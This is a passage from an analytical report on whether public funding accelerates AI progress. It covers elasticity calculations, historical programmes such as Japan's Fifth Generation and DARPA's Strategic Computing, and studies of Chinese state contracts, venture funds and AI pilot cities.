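Over a longer period, more funding does increase the number of researchers. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that when non-defence funding increases enough to raise the government's research stock by 1 percent, the number of researchers rises by up to 0.5 percent three to eight years later. The number of new doctorates in science and engineering rises by more than 1 percent after about ten years. The number of researchers eventually falls back, probably because the funding also falls.

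Chips raise the same problem. Suppose that a 1 percent rise in their price leads manufacturers to supply η percent more of them. If buyers increase their spending by a small percentage x, the number of chips they get rises by about

x × η / (1 + η).

If η is 1, half of any extra spending buys more chips and half goes into higher prices. If factories are already at full capacity, η is close to zero for a while, and nearly all the extra money goes into higher prices. The same could be true of the few people who have run very large training projects. The earlier figures on China's chip imports suggest that higher prices can absorb a lot of spending, although buyers may also have switched to better chips.

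Buying GPUs can still help the buyer. If the world's supply is fixed for a year and South Korea buys 10,000 GPUs, its developers get 10,000 that would otherwise have gone to developers elsewhere. This can help South Korea catch up, but it doesn't increase the world's total compute.

### From a percentage to a number of days

The effect of public money on total research depends on how large it is at the start and how private firms respond. Let s be the public share of all research spending in a field, and let e be the percentage by which private research rises when public money rises by 1 percent. Economists call e an elasticity. The public share contributes s to the growth of the total, and the private share, 1 − s, contributes (1 − s)e. So

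percentage rise in total research = [s + (1 − s)e] × percentage rise in public money.

Suppose that governments pay for a tenth of research in a field (s = 0.1) and that e is 0.5, close to the estimate of Moretti and colleagues. The expression in brackets is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, so a 10 percent rise in public money raises total research by 5.5 percent. If private firms do not respond at all, e is 0 and total research rises by only 1 percent.

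Where research inputs are already growing, such a rise again amounts to a lead in time. If inputs double every D months, the lead is

D × log₂(1 + rise in total research).

When inputs double every six months, a 5.5 percent increase equals about two weeks of growth, and a 1 percent increase equals about three days.

The six-month doubling time is an assumption, but a reasonable one for AI. It means fourfold growth each year, which is between the fivefold growth in compute for the largest training runs and the 2.7-fold growth in private computing capacity. The 5.5 percent equals about 12 days of growth at the faster of these rates and about 20 days at the slower.

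The lead lasts only while public money stays 10 percent above the path it would otherwise have followed, so a one-year grant gives a temporary lead. If the 5.5 percent overstates the increase in research because pay and prices rose, as Goolsbee described, the true increase is about 4 percent and the lead is about ten days. These leads are in inputs, and AI capability would arrive earlier by the same amount only if it depended on inputs alone and responded to them immediately.

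### Why the private response may not carry over to AI

Most of the two weeks comes from the private response. Of the 5.5 percent rise, the government pays for 1 percentage point and private firms for the other 4.5. The number of private dollars that each extra public dollar brings in is

e × (1 − s) / s.

At e = 0.5 and s = 0.1, this comes to $4.50. If s is 0.01, which may be closer to the situation in American AI, each public dollar would have to bring in almost $50. This is hard to believe, because companies that already plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI have little reason to add $50 million when a ministry gives a university $1 million.

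In aerospace, the same method gave 54 cents of additional private research per additional public dollar because public and private spending were similar in size. With an elasticity of 0.43, that figure implies private research was only about 1.25 times as large as public research. Moretti and colleagues' result is an average across industries and is a poor guide to an industry in which private firms spend a hundred times as much as the government.

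One could instead assume that the response in dollars, rather than in percentages, carries over to AI. If each public dollar brings in k private dollars, total research rises by s(1 + k) times the percentage rise in public money. The table shows the results under both assumptions for a 10 percent increase in public money, again with inputs that double every six months.

| Private response | Public share of 10 percent | Public share of 1 percent |
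|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent for each 1 percent of public money | 5.5 percent more research, 14 days | 5.05 percent, 13 days |
| 54 cents per public dollar, as in aerospace | 1.54 percent, 4 days | 0.154 percent, 10 hours |
| 20 cents per public dollar, the most Fieldhouse and Mertens found for non-defence research | 1.2 percent, 3 days | 0.12 percent, 8 hours |
| None | 1 percent, 2.6 days | 0.1 percent, 6 hours |

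With a fixed elasticity, cutting the public contribution by 90% shortens the lead by only a day, which makes little sense. A fixed response in dollars seems a better starting point, though it could also be wrong. Public money might bring in much more private investment if it paid for something firms needed but would not provide themselves, such as a shared dataset or a method anyone could use. It might bring in less if firms already had enough ideas and finance, and lacked only chips, electricity and experienced staff. A public programme could then even reduce private research, making k negative.

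Governments can also increase their AI budgets by much more than 10 percent, as South Korea has. Suppose that governments together funded 1 percent of AI research, that they all tripled their spending, and that each extra dollar attracted 20 cents of research spending from other sources. Total spending on AI research would rise by 2.4 percent, which would put AI development about six days ahead.

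Public money matters more in a country where private firms spend little. If the state pays for half of a country's AI research and doubles its contribution, the national total rises by 50 percent even if firms do not change their own spending. With the same six-month doubling time, the country would reach a given level of inputs about three and a half months sooner. A programme can help one country catch up substantially while having almost no effect on the frontier.

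### Lags in a fast-moving field

Fieldhouse and Mertens found productivity gains 8 to 15 years after Congress changed a research budget. If AI inputs kept doubling every six months, they would grow about 65,000-fold in eight years. Such growth almost certainly cannot last that long, but if a grant takes eight years to raise productivity, the field will still be very different by then from the one its sponsors had in mind.

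Several delays add up to this lag. After an increase in non-defence appropriations, research spending barely changed for the first six quarters and peaked after about six years. Students then needed time to finish their doctorates, and valuable patents became more common after 7 to 13 years. Companies also had to use the new knowledge before it could affect national productivity.

AI programmes can avoid some of these delays. A ministry that rents existing GPUs does not have to wait for a laboratory to open or a student to graduate. Motif released its model about five months after joining South Korea's contest. The wait for productivity gains matters less to a government that mainly wants a capable model. But a programme to train researchers or build a new computing centre could still take years to have much effect.

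The American return of 140 to 210 percent is a good argument for steady public support of research, much of it basic research whose eventual users are unknown. It is a much weaker argument for next year's GPU budget, because Fieldhouse and Mertens detected no productivity gain in the first few years.

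## Did earlier government AI programmes speed up the field?

Governments have paid for AI research since the 1960s, but they have run too few large programmes to assess with the statistical methods that economists apply to whole industries. Historians and evaluators have to study each programme separately, asking what it cost, what it produced, and what the same researchers would probably have done without it.

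### Britain after the Lighthill report

In the 1960s the Science Research Council, which funded university science in Britain, helped pay for a department of machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh. By the early 1970s the council worried that AI researchers were not delivering what they had promised, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025). It asked Sir James Lighthill, a mathematician from outside the field, for an independent assessment. Lighthill's *Artificial Intelligence* (1972) gave a lay person's view after two months of reading the literature.

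Lighthill saw some value in automating specific tasks and in using computers to study the brain. He was much more critical of work meant to connect the two, such as building general-purpose robots. One of his arguments concerned the "combinatorial explosion". If a program has ten options at each step, it has ten billion possible sequences to check for a ten-step proof, and a computer ten times as fast can search only one step further in the same time. Faster hardware alone would therefore not make blind search practical.

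The council cut its support for AI after it published the report in 1973, and many accounts treat Lighthill's criticisms as a major cause of the slump that followed. But the money would probably have shrunk anyway. Agar (2020) found in *What is science for?* that the council had steered Lighthill before he began, so his report was partly a product of its doubts. The Edinburgh researchers were also quarrelling among themselves. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) describes how American computer researchers lost funding in the mid-1970s for reasons unrelated to Lighthill's report.

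The cuts probably did little to slow AI progress worldwide, since most of the research was in the United States, but they weakened Britain's position. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, had largely agreed with Lighthill in 1973, but in October 1982 he and a colleague recommended significantly upgrading Edinburgh's staff and facilities. By then Japan had given officials a new reason to spend.

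### Japan's Fifth Generation

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began a project to build what it called the fifth generation of computers. Its earlier programmes had helped Japanese companies catch up. This time officials wanted original research that would advance the field, and they accepted the risk, according to *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993). The project lasted eleven years and cost about 54 billion yen, all of it paid by MITI. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) converts this to $417 million.

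The planners chose logic programming as the basis for both the software and the hardware. The programmer writes down facts and rules, such as "Socrates is a man" and "all men are mortal", and the computer works out what follows. The planners expected future computers to spend much of their time on such deductions, and set out to build a machine with about 1,000 processors that could make between 100 million and 1 billion of them a second.

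The Fifth Generation project's researchers started with Prolog, a logic language from Europe, but it had no good way to express many steps happening at once, which a machine with 1,000 processors needs. Kazunori Ueda, one of the researchers, designed a new language to solve this problem. By 1992 the project had parallel computers with about 1,000 processors in total and an operating system to run them. ICOT, the institute that did the work, reports in its *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* that some programs ran dozens to hundreds of times faster than on a single processor. This is a respectable result, but it only compares the machine with one of its own processors, so it does not show that a buyer would have been better off with it than with an ordinary commercial computer.

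Shapiro (1992), a computer scientist whose work had influenced Ueda's language, came to Tokyo to evaluate the project. He judged that it had reached its technical goals and shown that its approach was practical, but had not shown that it was better than the alternatives. He blamed this partly on the project developing artificial applications itself instead of leaving applications to people who needed them. The software also ran only on the project's own machines, so few outsiders could try it. Shapiro called his fellow reviewers the "Logic Programming Mafia" and believed in logic programming himself, which makes his criticisms more credible than his praise.

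He proposed about 50 grants of 10 million yen a year each to outside research groups, and expected them to achieve much more than another in-house team would. Together, the grants would have cost about a tenth of the project's average annual budget.

A June 1992 New York Times story, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, reported that the Fifth Generation project had missed many of its goals and that Japanese computer companies did not want the technology. The industry had moved in another direction while MITI kept to its plan. In *Japan's technology policy*, Nakamura and Shibuya (1996) argue that MITI wanted to fund basic research that would benefit everyone, and that industrial competitiveness was never the aim. The project did better by that standard. In *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, Odagiri (1997) credits it with spreading knowledge between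 companies in a country where few people changed employers. The companies did this by lending their researchers to a temporary institute. But Odagiri doubts that the project is a good model for later ones.

Private companies would almost certainly not have built these machines without MITI's money. That is only weak evidence that the money was well spent, because the engineers might have done something more useful at their own companies. However, The Times reported that hundreds or perhaps thousands of them learned advanced computer science through the project.

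The largest effect of Japan's Fifth Generation project may have been on other governments. Garvey (2020), in *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race*, argues that it set off an international race that lasted more than a decade. Britain responded with the Alvey Programme, which Policy@Manchester's *To every thing there is a season* (2018) describes as a £350 million collaboration between companies and universities. The programme covered information technology in general as well as AI. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, considers the project's main impact outside Japan to be the new ways governments organised research. In South Korea, Hwang (1992), in *제 5세대 컴퓨터 硏究의 功過*, noted that an accurate verdict on the project would matter for other countries' national programmes.

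### The American attempt at machine intelligence

The main American programme of the period was the Strategic Computing Initiative, run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky research for the US military. Fear of Japan helped persuade Congress to fund it, though President Reagan's military build-up and DARPA's own ambitions mattered too. Roland and Shiman put the cost at $1,000,417,775.68 between 1983 and 1993. DARPA aimed to create machine intelligence and promised to demonstrate it with a self-driving army vehicle, an assistant for air force pilots, and a system to help naval commanders plan battles.

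DARPA arranged the research in layers. Better chips would go into new parallel computers, the computers would run better AI software, and the software would control vehicles and advise pilots. The army's vehicle therefore needed every layer to work. If, for example, it depended on five independent advances, each with an 80 percent chance of success, four would succeed on average, but the chance of all five succeeding would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. A programme like this can easily miss its main goal and still produce many useful parts, which is roughly what happened.

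Expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists, never became the general-purpose tool the planners had promised. Computer vision also disappointed. DARPA cancelled both the army's vehicle and the pilot's assistant. The navy got two planning systems that it used extensively, and a logistics program called DART helped move an army corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf in 1990. Roland and Shiman repeat a claim that DART alone justified everything the programme spent on AI. They give no calculation, and the claim concerns DART's value in a war, not the pace of AI research.

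The programme did better with hardware. DARPA backed several competing designs for parallel computers. Intel built a series of prototypes, each adding a major new component so that engineers could see what difference it made. Researchers liked one of them, the Delta, so much that they raised money for a larger version, and DARPA added $9.3 million. Thinking Machines, the company behind another design, had more trouble finding customers outside government and later went bankrupt. Ninety percent of its parallel computers went to federal agencies or defence contractors, according to "Computer technology", John Alic's 2003 review of Roland and Shiman's book in *Issues in Science and Technology*.

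Some of the most useful spending was on shared facilities. DARPA's MOSIS service, which started before the programme, manufactured small batches of chips that university researchers had designed. Few universities could have paid a factory to do this. Roland and Shiman conclude that MOSIS sped up the development of both chips and researchers.

DARPA managed the programme erratically. Officials tried at least eight schemes for running it, and in the late 1980s one director cut AI funding and his successor restored it. Steadier management might have helped, but *ARPA and SCI*, another review of the book, suggests that it was too early for many of the goals, in which case more money would not have achieved them either.

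Commercial computers would have kept improving without DARPA's Strategic Computing programme. NavLab III, a self-driving vehicle that Carnegie Mellon University developed with DARPA's support, used a laptop from outside the programme. Parallel computers would probably have arrived later without the programme, because DARPA paid for them when there were few private buyers. It is hard to estimate how much later because, as Alic points out, Roland and Shiman do not report what DARPA and other agencies spent on similar work before and after Congress provided the new money.

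### Speech tests, desert races and neural networks

Speech recognition met or exceeded the goals that DARPA had set for it in 1983. Charles Wayne took over this part of Strategic Computing in 1988, and by early 1990 it consisted of 14 projects at 11 institutions. His most important contribution, in Roland and Shiman's view, was a standard library of spoken sounds. The teams met once a year and ran their systems on the same samples, so everyone could see which methods worked best. By late 1989 a system called Sphinx could recognise 1,000 words from any speaker with 94 percent accuracy, though it could not yet cope with noise or natural grammar.

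Companies such as IBM and AT&T were also working on speech recognition and would have continued without DARPA. But they had little reason to pay for recordings and tests that their competitors could use, so the shared tests were the part of the research least likely to happen without public money.

DARPA later applied a similar idea to driverless cars. In 2004 it offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle was fastest to complete a course of about 140 miles in the Mojave Desert. None got further than eight miles. A year later five vehicles finished a course of similar length, and Stanford University won $2 million. Carnegie Mellon won a third contest, in a mock city, in 2007. Google started its own driverless-car project in 2009 under Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team.

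DARPA's prizes for driverless vehicles were cheap, but the full cost was higher because DARPA also ran the contests and the teams paid for most of their own work. Carnegie Mellon could also draw on two decades of experience with vehicles like the NavLabs. Strategic Computing had paid for some of that experience, so part of that programme's return came more than ten years after it ended. Cheaper computers and better laser sensors would probably have led to driverless cars eventually, but the contests brought teams together when few companies were interested.

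Canada's support for neural networks is perhaps the best-known case of a small grant that succeeded. Neural networks learn from examples instead of following rules written by people, and most AI researchers had lost interest in them by the late 1990s. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which gets much of its money from governments, had helped bring Geoffrey Hinton to Toronto in 1987. In 2004 it gave him a programme that funded a small group of researchers to meet and work together. In 2012 Hinton and two students won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network trained on two GPUs made for video games. Most leading AI systems now use neural networks.

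The breakthrough would probably have come within a few years without Canadian funding, because a group in Lugano, Switzerland, had already won smaller contests in 2011 with neural networks trained on GPUs. It might have taken longer, though, if Hinton and his colleagues had left the field. Canadian money may have helped to advance AI, but much of the commercial benefit went abroad. Google bought Hinton's company in 2013, and the first companies to profit from the breakthrough on a large scale were American.

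### Why some bets did better

MITI committed the Fifth Generation to a single approach, while DARPA supported several kinds of parallel computer and had 14 speech projects. Roland and Shiman suggest that perhaps 85 percent of DARPA's attempts fail. If each project has that chance of failing, backing ten independent projects instead of one cuts the chance of getting nothing from 85 percent to about 20 percent (0.85¹⁰). This assumes that a project is as likely to succeed with a tenth of the money, which is reasonable for a new algorithm but less so for a large training run.

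Funding many small projects is more useful if someone can tell which of them are working. The speech researchers learned this every year, and the driverless-car teams in a day. Fifth Generation researchers mostly compared their machines with their own earlier ones, so they had no similar warning that commercial computers were catching up.

Hardware affected all of these programmes. Japan's researchers designed special computers for their software, then needed a two-year follow-up project to adapt the software to ordinary ones. Hinton's team used chips whose development millions of video-game players had already paid for. An idea that a government has supported for decades may work only once affordable hardware exists, and that often depends on a different industry.

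The value of patience is harder to judge. Canada benefited from it, but MITI was patient too, and the New York Times concluded that persistence had become a liability for Japan. Canada spent much less, so it would have lost little if neural networks had never worked.

### Picking winners afterwards

These lessons depend on which cases people choose, and they usually choose after learning how the cases turned out. Canada's grants are famous because neural networks succeeded. Other governments must have supported unfashionable ideas that stayed unfashionable, but hardly anyone writes histories of those. Suppose governments made 100 such grants of $1 million each and two led to a breakthrough. Someone who studied only those two would conclude that a breakthrough costs $1 million, when the average cost was $50 million. Failed large programmes are much easier to find than failed small grants,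 so the comparison favours small grants even if they are no better on average.

The boundaries between cases are also somewhat arbitrary. The speech tests are a good example of modest, well-designed public funding, but they were part of Strategic Computing, a billion-dollar programme that missed its main goal. A critic who counts the successes separately will find that the rest failed.

In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, Bowen contrasts the huge sums that Strategic Computing spent on AI with the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee developed with almost no funding. He wonders what would have happened if the programme had funded networking instead. But nobody in 1983 could have known that the web was coming, and DARPA had already paid for the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet on which the web runs.

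### Patents that rely on public research

In *Government-funded research increasingly fuels innovation*, Fleming, Greene and colleagues (2019) avoided choosing cases by examining every US patent granted to American inventors since 1926. They counted a patent as relying on federal research if the government owned it, if it acknowledged government support, or if it cited a patent or scientific paper that did. The share of patents that relied on federal research peaked at 30.0 percent in 2011 and was 28.2 percent in 2017. Among US patents granted to foreign inventors in 2017, it was 12.4 percent.

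Start-ups relied on federal research more than companies overall did. Between 1976 and 2016, 34.6 percent of patents held by venture-backed firms cited it, compared with 21.7 percent of all corporate patents. Patents that relied on federal research tended to be more important. Fleming and colleagues matched company patents that cited federally supported patents with similar ones that did not, and found that the first group received an average of 3.39 more citations over the next five years.

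These figures show that public research is widely useful to inventors, but not how many inventions would not exist without it. A patent counts if it cites public research once, even if the inventor learned little from the work or could have learned the same thing elsewhere. If the government had not paid for a discovery, a company or another country might have made it a little later. Inventors who draw on public science may also be working on more promising problems, which would help to explain why other inventors cite their patents more often. Fleming and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot compare their results with a world without federal funding, or tell how much private research that funding crowded out.

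They also leave out benefits that citations do not capture, such as the training of researchers, so the true contribution could be larger than 28.2 percent. Their article gives no separate figure for AI, and patents are a weak measure of progress in that field anyway. They do mention the patent for PageRank, the method behind Google's original search engine. It acknowledges government support, but Google's founders might have developed PageRank without that support.

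## What did state support do for Chinese AI firms and cities?

China has thousands of AI firms and hundreds of local governments that support them in different ways, so economists can make statistical comparisons that were impossible for programmes like Japan's Fifth Generation. They have studied police contracts, state investment funds and the cities the science ministry named as AI pilots. The best evidence of an effect comes from the police contracts, which were not research funding.

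### Police contracts and facial recognition

Facial-recognition developers need many images of the same faces from different angles, and Chinese police forces collect them in enormous numbers. A firm that wins a police contract can train its algorithms on footage from street cameras, then use those algorithms in other products, such as software that follows shoppers around a store. But the contract could also slow the firm's commercial work by keeping its engineers busy with police software. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) tested which effect was larger.

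Beraja and colleagues identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms and looked for them in nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. About 1,100 of the firms had won at least one contract, and 919 had won their first contract from the police or another security agency. One police department in Heilongjiang province, for example, ordered a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. Chinese firms must register new software and major upgrades with the industry ministry, so the researchers could count each firm's products. They trained a neural network to sort the products into commercial, government and general-purpose software.

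Beraja and colleagues could not see how much data each firm received, so they estimated it from the number of high-resolution cameras per resident that governments in the area had already bought. A dense network films the same people repeatedly, which makes the footage more useful for training. They called a contract data-rich if the area had more cameras per person than the median when the firm won it, and data-poor if it had fewer.

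Comparing firms that won contracts with firms that did not would be misleading, because the winners were older and better funded. Beraja and colleagues used a triple difference instead. They compared each firm's output before and after its first police contract, adjusted for the trend across the sample, and then compared the change at firms with data-rich contracts with the change at firms with data-poor ones. Three years after a data-poor contract, firms had released 5.8 more commercial products than their earlier output and the general trend would predict. After a data-rich contract the figure was 7.7. The estimated effect of the extra data is the difference:

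7.7 − 5.8 = 1.9 commercial products,

or about 20 percent of what the firms had released before the contract. Data-rich contracts also led to 2.9 more government products, so the commercial gain came despite the extra police work.

The firms that won data-rich contracts were stronger from the start. They averaged $35.3 million in capital and 27 software products already released, compared with $19.9 million and 21 for the others. The triple difference removes the effect of a lasting advantage, but it doesn't rule out that the stronger firms were about to grow faster anyway. There is some evidence against this. The two groups' output did not differ measurably in the two years before the contract, and the estimate barely changed when Beraja and colleagues allowed output to change differently over time for firms with more capital and software. The estimate also held up without contracts from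 Beijing and Shanghai, and without firms that sold to a government in their home province, so political connections probably don't explain it.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 2.9 products, and after 18 months the difference was only 0.5 products, which could easily have been chance. In a test, the neural network identified the right type of customer for only 72 percent of products, so it may have counted some of the extra police software as commercial. However, a stricter threshold gave similar results.

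This effect came from data and demand, not research grants. The police were buying a service, and every firm in the comparison had sold them one. Subsidies for the whole industry affected both groups, so they do not explain the difference between them. The figure of 1.9 products is therefore an estimate of what more data added. Firms evidently wanted the data, since more of them bid for data-rich contracts, and at lower prices. The 5.8 products that followed even data-poor contracts may partly reflect demand, because a contract brings income, experience and a reputation. But that figure is weaker evidence, because a firm may also seek police work when it is already about to expand.

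The measured gain was small for the industry as a whole. If each of the 387 firms with data-rich contracts released 1.9 extra products, that adds up to about 700, compared with more than 46,000 commercial products released by all the firms in the study. The larger figure excludes products that contract winners released after their first contract. Government data could have contributed more than this estimate, because data-poor contracts also gave firms some footage and many firms won further contracts later. Beraja and colleagues suggest that government data helped Chinese firms become world leaders in facial recognition. This is plausible, especially if the data improved the leading firms' best products, but a count of products cannot confirm it.

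Governments also hold useful data on health and geography, which they could share without a surveillance programme and its harm to privacy. Beraja and colleagues warn that giving data only to selected firms could discourage new competitors. South Korea's contest partly avoids this by sharing its datasets with all the teams.

### State venture capital

State investment funds supply money rather than data, and on a much larger scale than government purchases of AI. Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, put those purchases at $5.6 billion a year in China. By 2023, guidance funds had invested $184 billion in AI firms. Because state money often reaches a firm through other funds, the researchers traced the investments of 1,863 government funds through up to four layers of ownership. They estimated total investment across all sectors at $912 billion in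 the decade to mid-2023.

These totals are less precise than they look. Beraja, Peng and colleagues describe the $912 billion both as money invested and as the funds' total capital, which can differ. They also defined AI broadly, searching company registrations for terms such as "big data", "robotics" and "automation". About 1.4 million firms matched, and 9,623 of them received state investment. A summary by Stanford researchers, SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, mistakenly spreads the money across all 1.4 million. If most of the $184 billion arrived in the last ten years, the average was about $18 billion a year. That is more than twice Acharya and Arnold's highest estimate of what guidance funds put into AI in 2018. The broad definition of AI may be one reason for the difference.

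AI made up 23 percent of government funds' investment and 21 percent of private funds' investment, so the state favoured AI only slightly more than private investors did. The two differed more in where they invested. Private funds cluster in rich coastal provinces, and some poorer provinces have almost none. Government funds are spread roughly in proportion to the number of AI firms, with somewhat more in poor provinces. Because China restricts where people can live, some entrepreneurs cannot move to the cities where private investors are, and a local state fund may find good firms that those investors would miss. But local funds generally have to invest in their own area, so the wider spread is not in itself a sign of success.

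Government funds invested in AI firms that had produced less software, and those firms then grew faster in percentage terms. The table shows each group's lead over AI firms with no venture funding.

| Lead over AI firms without venture funding | Government funds | Private funds |
|---|---|---|
| Software products before investment | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| Software products by 2023, adjusted for age and earlier output | 6.3 | 14.4 |
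| Growth in software products, with the same adjustment | 507 percentage points | 380 percentage points |

The faster growth is partly due to the lower starting point. A firm that goes from one product to six grows by 500 percent, while a firm that goes from three to 15 grows by 400 percent but adds more than twice as many products. In 2023, privately backed firms were still far ahead in total output.

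It is also unclear how much of the growth the state's money caused. Unfunded firms are a poor comparison group. The average firm among the 1.4 million had registered fewer than one software product by 2023, and many may have been AI firms in name only. Beraja, Peng and colleagues adjusted for a firm's age, province and earlier software, but fund managers know much more about a firm before they invest.

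Beraja, Peng and colleagues' results suggest that managers use this knowledge. Firms with investment from a government fund in their home region had released no more software beforehand than firms backed only by government funds from elsewhere, but by 2023 they had released 1.7 more products. The researchers take this as a sign that local managers can recognise promising firms. If so, some of those firms would have done well anyway, and comparing them with unfunded firms overstates the effect of the money. Alternatively, local governments may have helped their firms in other ways after investing, for example with contracts or cheap land. Either way, the results are evidence against the idea that officials just gave money to well-connected firms with no ability.

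### Do private investors follow the state?

Both government and private funds invested in 4,115 AI firms, and in about 71 percent of these the government money came first. State investment may have attracted the private money, but if state funds simply invest in younger firms, private investors will tend to come second even if they ignore what the state does. The 71 percent also leaves out the 5,508 firms, 57 percent of all those with state backing, that had received no private venture capital.

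Comparing types of state investment is more informative. Beraja, Peng and colleagues studied firms in which a government fund had invested before any private fund did. Private investors were most likely to follow when a government fund from the firm's home region had invested directly. They were 21 percentage points less likely to follow when a government fund from elsewhere had invested through another fund. The gap was 23 points for firms that had previously produced little software and 14 points for those that had produced more.

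Beraja, Peng and colleagues think that direct state investment signals to private investors that a firm is good or fits future policy, which matters most when investors can learn little from the firm's record. This is plausible, but officials may pick the most promising firms, which private investors might have found later anyway. The signal can also redirect private money without increasing it, if a fund that follows the state into one AI firm drops its plans to invest in another.

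Cheng, Xu and Yang come closer to testing cause and effect in *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China*. A 2014 budget law made it harder for local governments to pay subsidies, which gave officials who still wanted growth a reason to set up investment funds instead. The researchers compared cities that had relied heavily on subsidies with cities that had not, before and after the law. For each additional 1 percent of reliance on subsidies, government venture investment rose by 0.38 percent and private venture investment by 0.35 percent.

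Because the law was national, this result does not depend on which firms managers chose. But heavily subsidised cities might have attracted more private investors for other reasons, such as a growing technology industry. The study also covers all sectors, so its result may not hold for AI. Since the new funds partly replaced subsidies, the result shows the effect of changing the form of support rather than increasing spending.

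Beraja, Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence doesn't establish that the funds were worth their cost. If government money caused the whole lead of 6.3 products at all 9,623 firms, it would have produced about 60,000 products, at roughly $3 million of investment each. This is not a true price, because firms also spent the money on things other than software, and the funds own shares that they may be able to sell. Whether the spending was worthwhile still depends heavily on the value of the products, which nobody has measured. A study like Howell's, comparing firms that narrowly won support with firms that narrowly missed it, would provide much more convincing evidence.

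### The AI pilot cities

China's science ministry named 18 AI pilot zones between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of them cities. According to CSET's *China Creates National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zones* (2020), the zones receive financial support and favourable local regulations, and in return they test practical uses of AI. Because the ministry named the zones in batches, researchers can use difference-in-differences to compare cities that had joined with cities that had not, and dozens of Chinese studies have done something similar.

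Lin (2026), in *Enhancing Enterprise Artificial Intelligence Technology via Innovation-Driven Policies*, examined companies on China's stock exchanges from 2015 to 2023, using 34,058 yearly observations. Lin measured a company's AI technology by counting how often 71 AI-related terms appeared in its annual report. Pilot status raised this count (plus one) by about 48 percent (a coefficient of 0.389 on the logarithm). When Lin counted AI patents instead, the increase was about 4 percent (a coefficient of 0.035).

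The gap between 48 and 4 percent matters because a company can easily write about AI in its annual report, and a company in a pilot city has good reason to do so if local officials are handing out AI subsidies. Patents are harder to get, but they can also take years, so some of the effect on patents may not have appeared by 2023.

Lin's estimate also varies with the algorithm used. Lin used double machine learning, in which an algorithm predicts both a company's AI count and its pilot status from characteristics such as its age, size and debts. The researcher then tests whether the unpredicted parts of the two are related. Lin's main estimate uses an algorithm called a random forest. With other standard algorithms, the coefficient ranges from 0.086 to 0.669, or from 9 to 95 percent. Lin regards these results as confirmation because they are all positive, but such a wide range leaves the size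 of the effect very uncertain.

*How Does Artificial Intelligence Policy Empower New Quality Productive Forces?* (Luo and Wu, 2026) used difference-in-differences and found that pilot status raised a city's score on an index of "new quality productive forces" by at least 5.84 percent. The phrase is the Chinese leadership's term for growth based on advanced technology, and the index combines measures of workers, equipment, technology, organisation and data. Luo and Wu find that part of the effect came through innovation, but it is hard to know what a 5.84 percent rise in such a broad index means for AI research.

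Other studies look at new firms. *Impact of national new generation artificial intelligence innovation and development pilot zones* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines the entry of firms in what officials call future industries. *Leveraging artificial intelligence policy for inclusive and sustainable youth entrepreneurship* (Wang) uses household surveys from 2014 to 2022 to study businesses started by young adults. The effects of AI policy on new firms are particularly hard to separate from the effects of other events.

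### Strong cities and an AI boom

Pilot cities were already strong in AI when China's Ministry of Science and Technology chose them, because its rules required it. The ministry's *Guidelines for National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zone* (2019) required AI institutes at local universities, leading research teams, a core AI industry worth more than 5 billion yuan, and an existing AI plan with its own fund. The vice minister's figure for the industry across the whole country in 2019 was 51 billion yuan. At most ten cities could have qualified by that count, so the science ministry must have counted more broadly or applied the rule loosely.

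Difference-in-differences accounts for pilot cities starting ahead, but not for the possibility that they were already growing faster. If the number of AI firms would grow by 20 percent a year in pilot cities and 10 percent elsewhere with or without the policy, then after three years the number in pilot cities will have risen by about 30 percent relative to the number elsewhere (1.2³/1.1³ ≈ 1.30). A simple comparison would wrongly show all of that gain as an effect of the policy.

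Researchers usually check for this by testing whether the two groups were already diverging before the policy began. That check misses anything that helped strong cities later, such as the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In *AI as "Co-founder"*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025) used Chinese company registrations to show that new firms surged after the release in areas where more people already had AI skills. The ministry had required pilot cities to have AI institutes and research teams, so these cities would probably have gained more from ChatGPT even without pilot status. In any study of firm entry that runs past 2022, this surge could look like an effect of the policy.

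Lin tried to correct for selection by using the ruggedness of the local terrain, which affects the cost of building networks but should not directly affect a company's AI technology. But Lin multiplied ruggedness by pilot status, so the variable is zero in every city the ministry did not choose and still depends on the ministry's choice. Comparing companies within the same province is more useful, and reduces the coefficient only slightly, to 0.355. A pilot city such as Chengdu is still very different from a small town in the same province, however.

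A better comparison may be possible between the pilot cities and those that nearly qualified, which would be much more similar to them than the average Chinese city is. Officials presumably know which cities those are, because cities had to apply for pilot status and the ministry's rules require experts to review each plan.

### Eighteen decisions and thousands of firms

Lin's evidence is weaker than its 34,058 observations make it look, because the ministry chose which places to support rather than which companies, and it made only 18 such choices. Companies in the same city also share a labour market, a local government and the local economy, so a good year for Shenzhen can raise the results of hundreds of companies at once.

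Statisticians have a simple formula for this problem. If each city has m companies, and ρ is the correlation between companies in the same city, the true variance of an estimate is about

1 + (m − 1)ρ

times what it would be if the companies were independent. With 100 companies per city and a correlation of only 0.05, the variance is six times as large and the standard error about 2.4 times as large. Lin's patent coefficient of 0.035 has a reported standard error of 0.009. Multiplying that by 2.4 gives 0.022, and the effect could then easily be zero. Lin reports robust standard errors, which do not by themselves correct for companies sharing a city.

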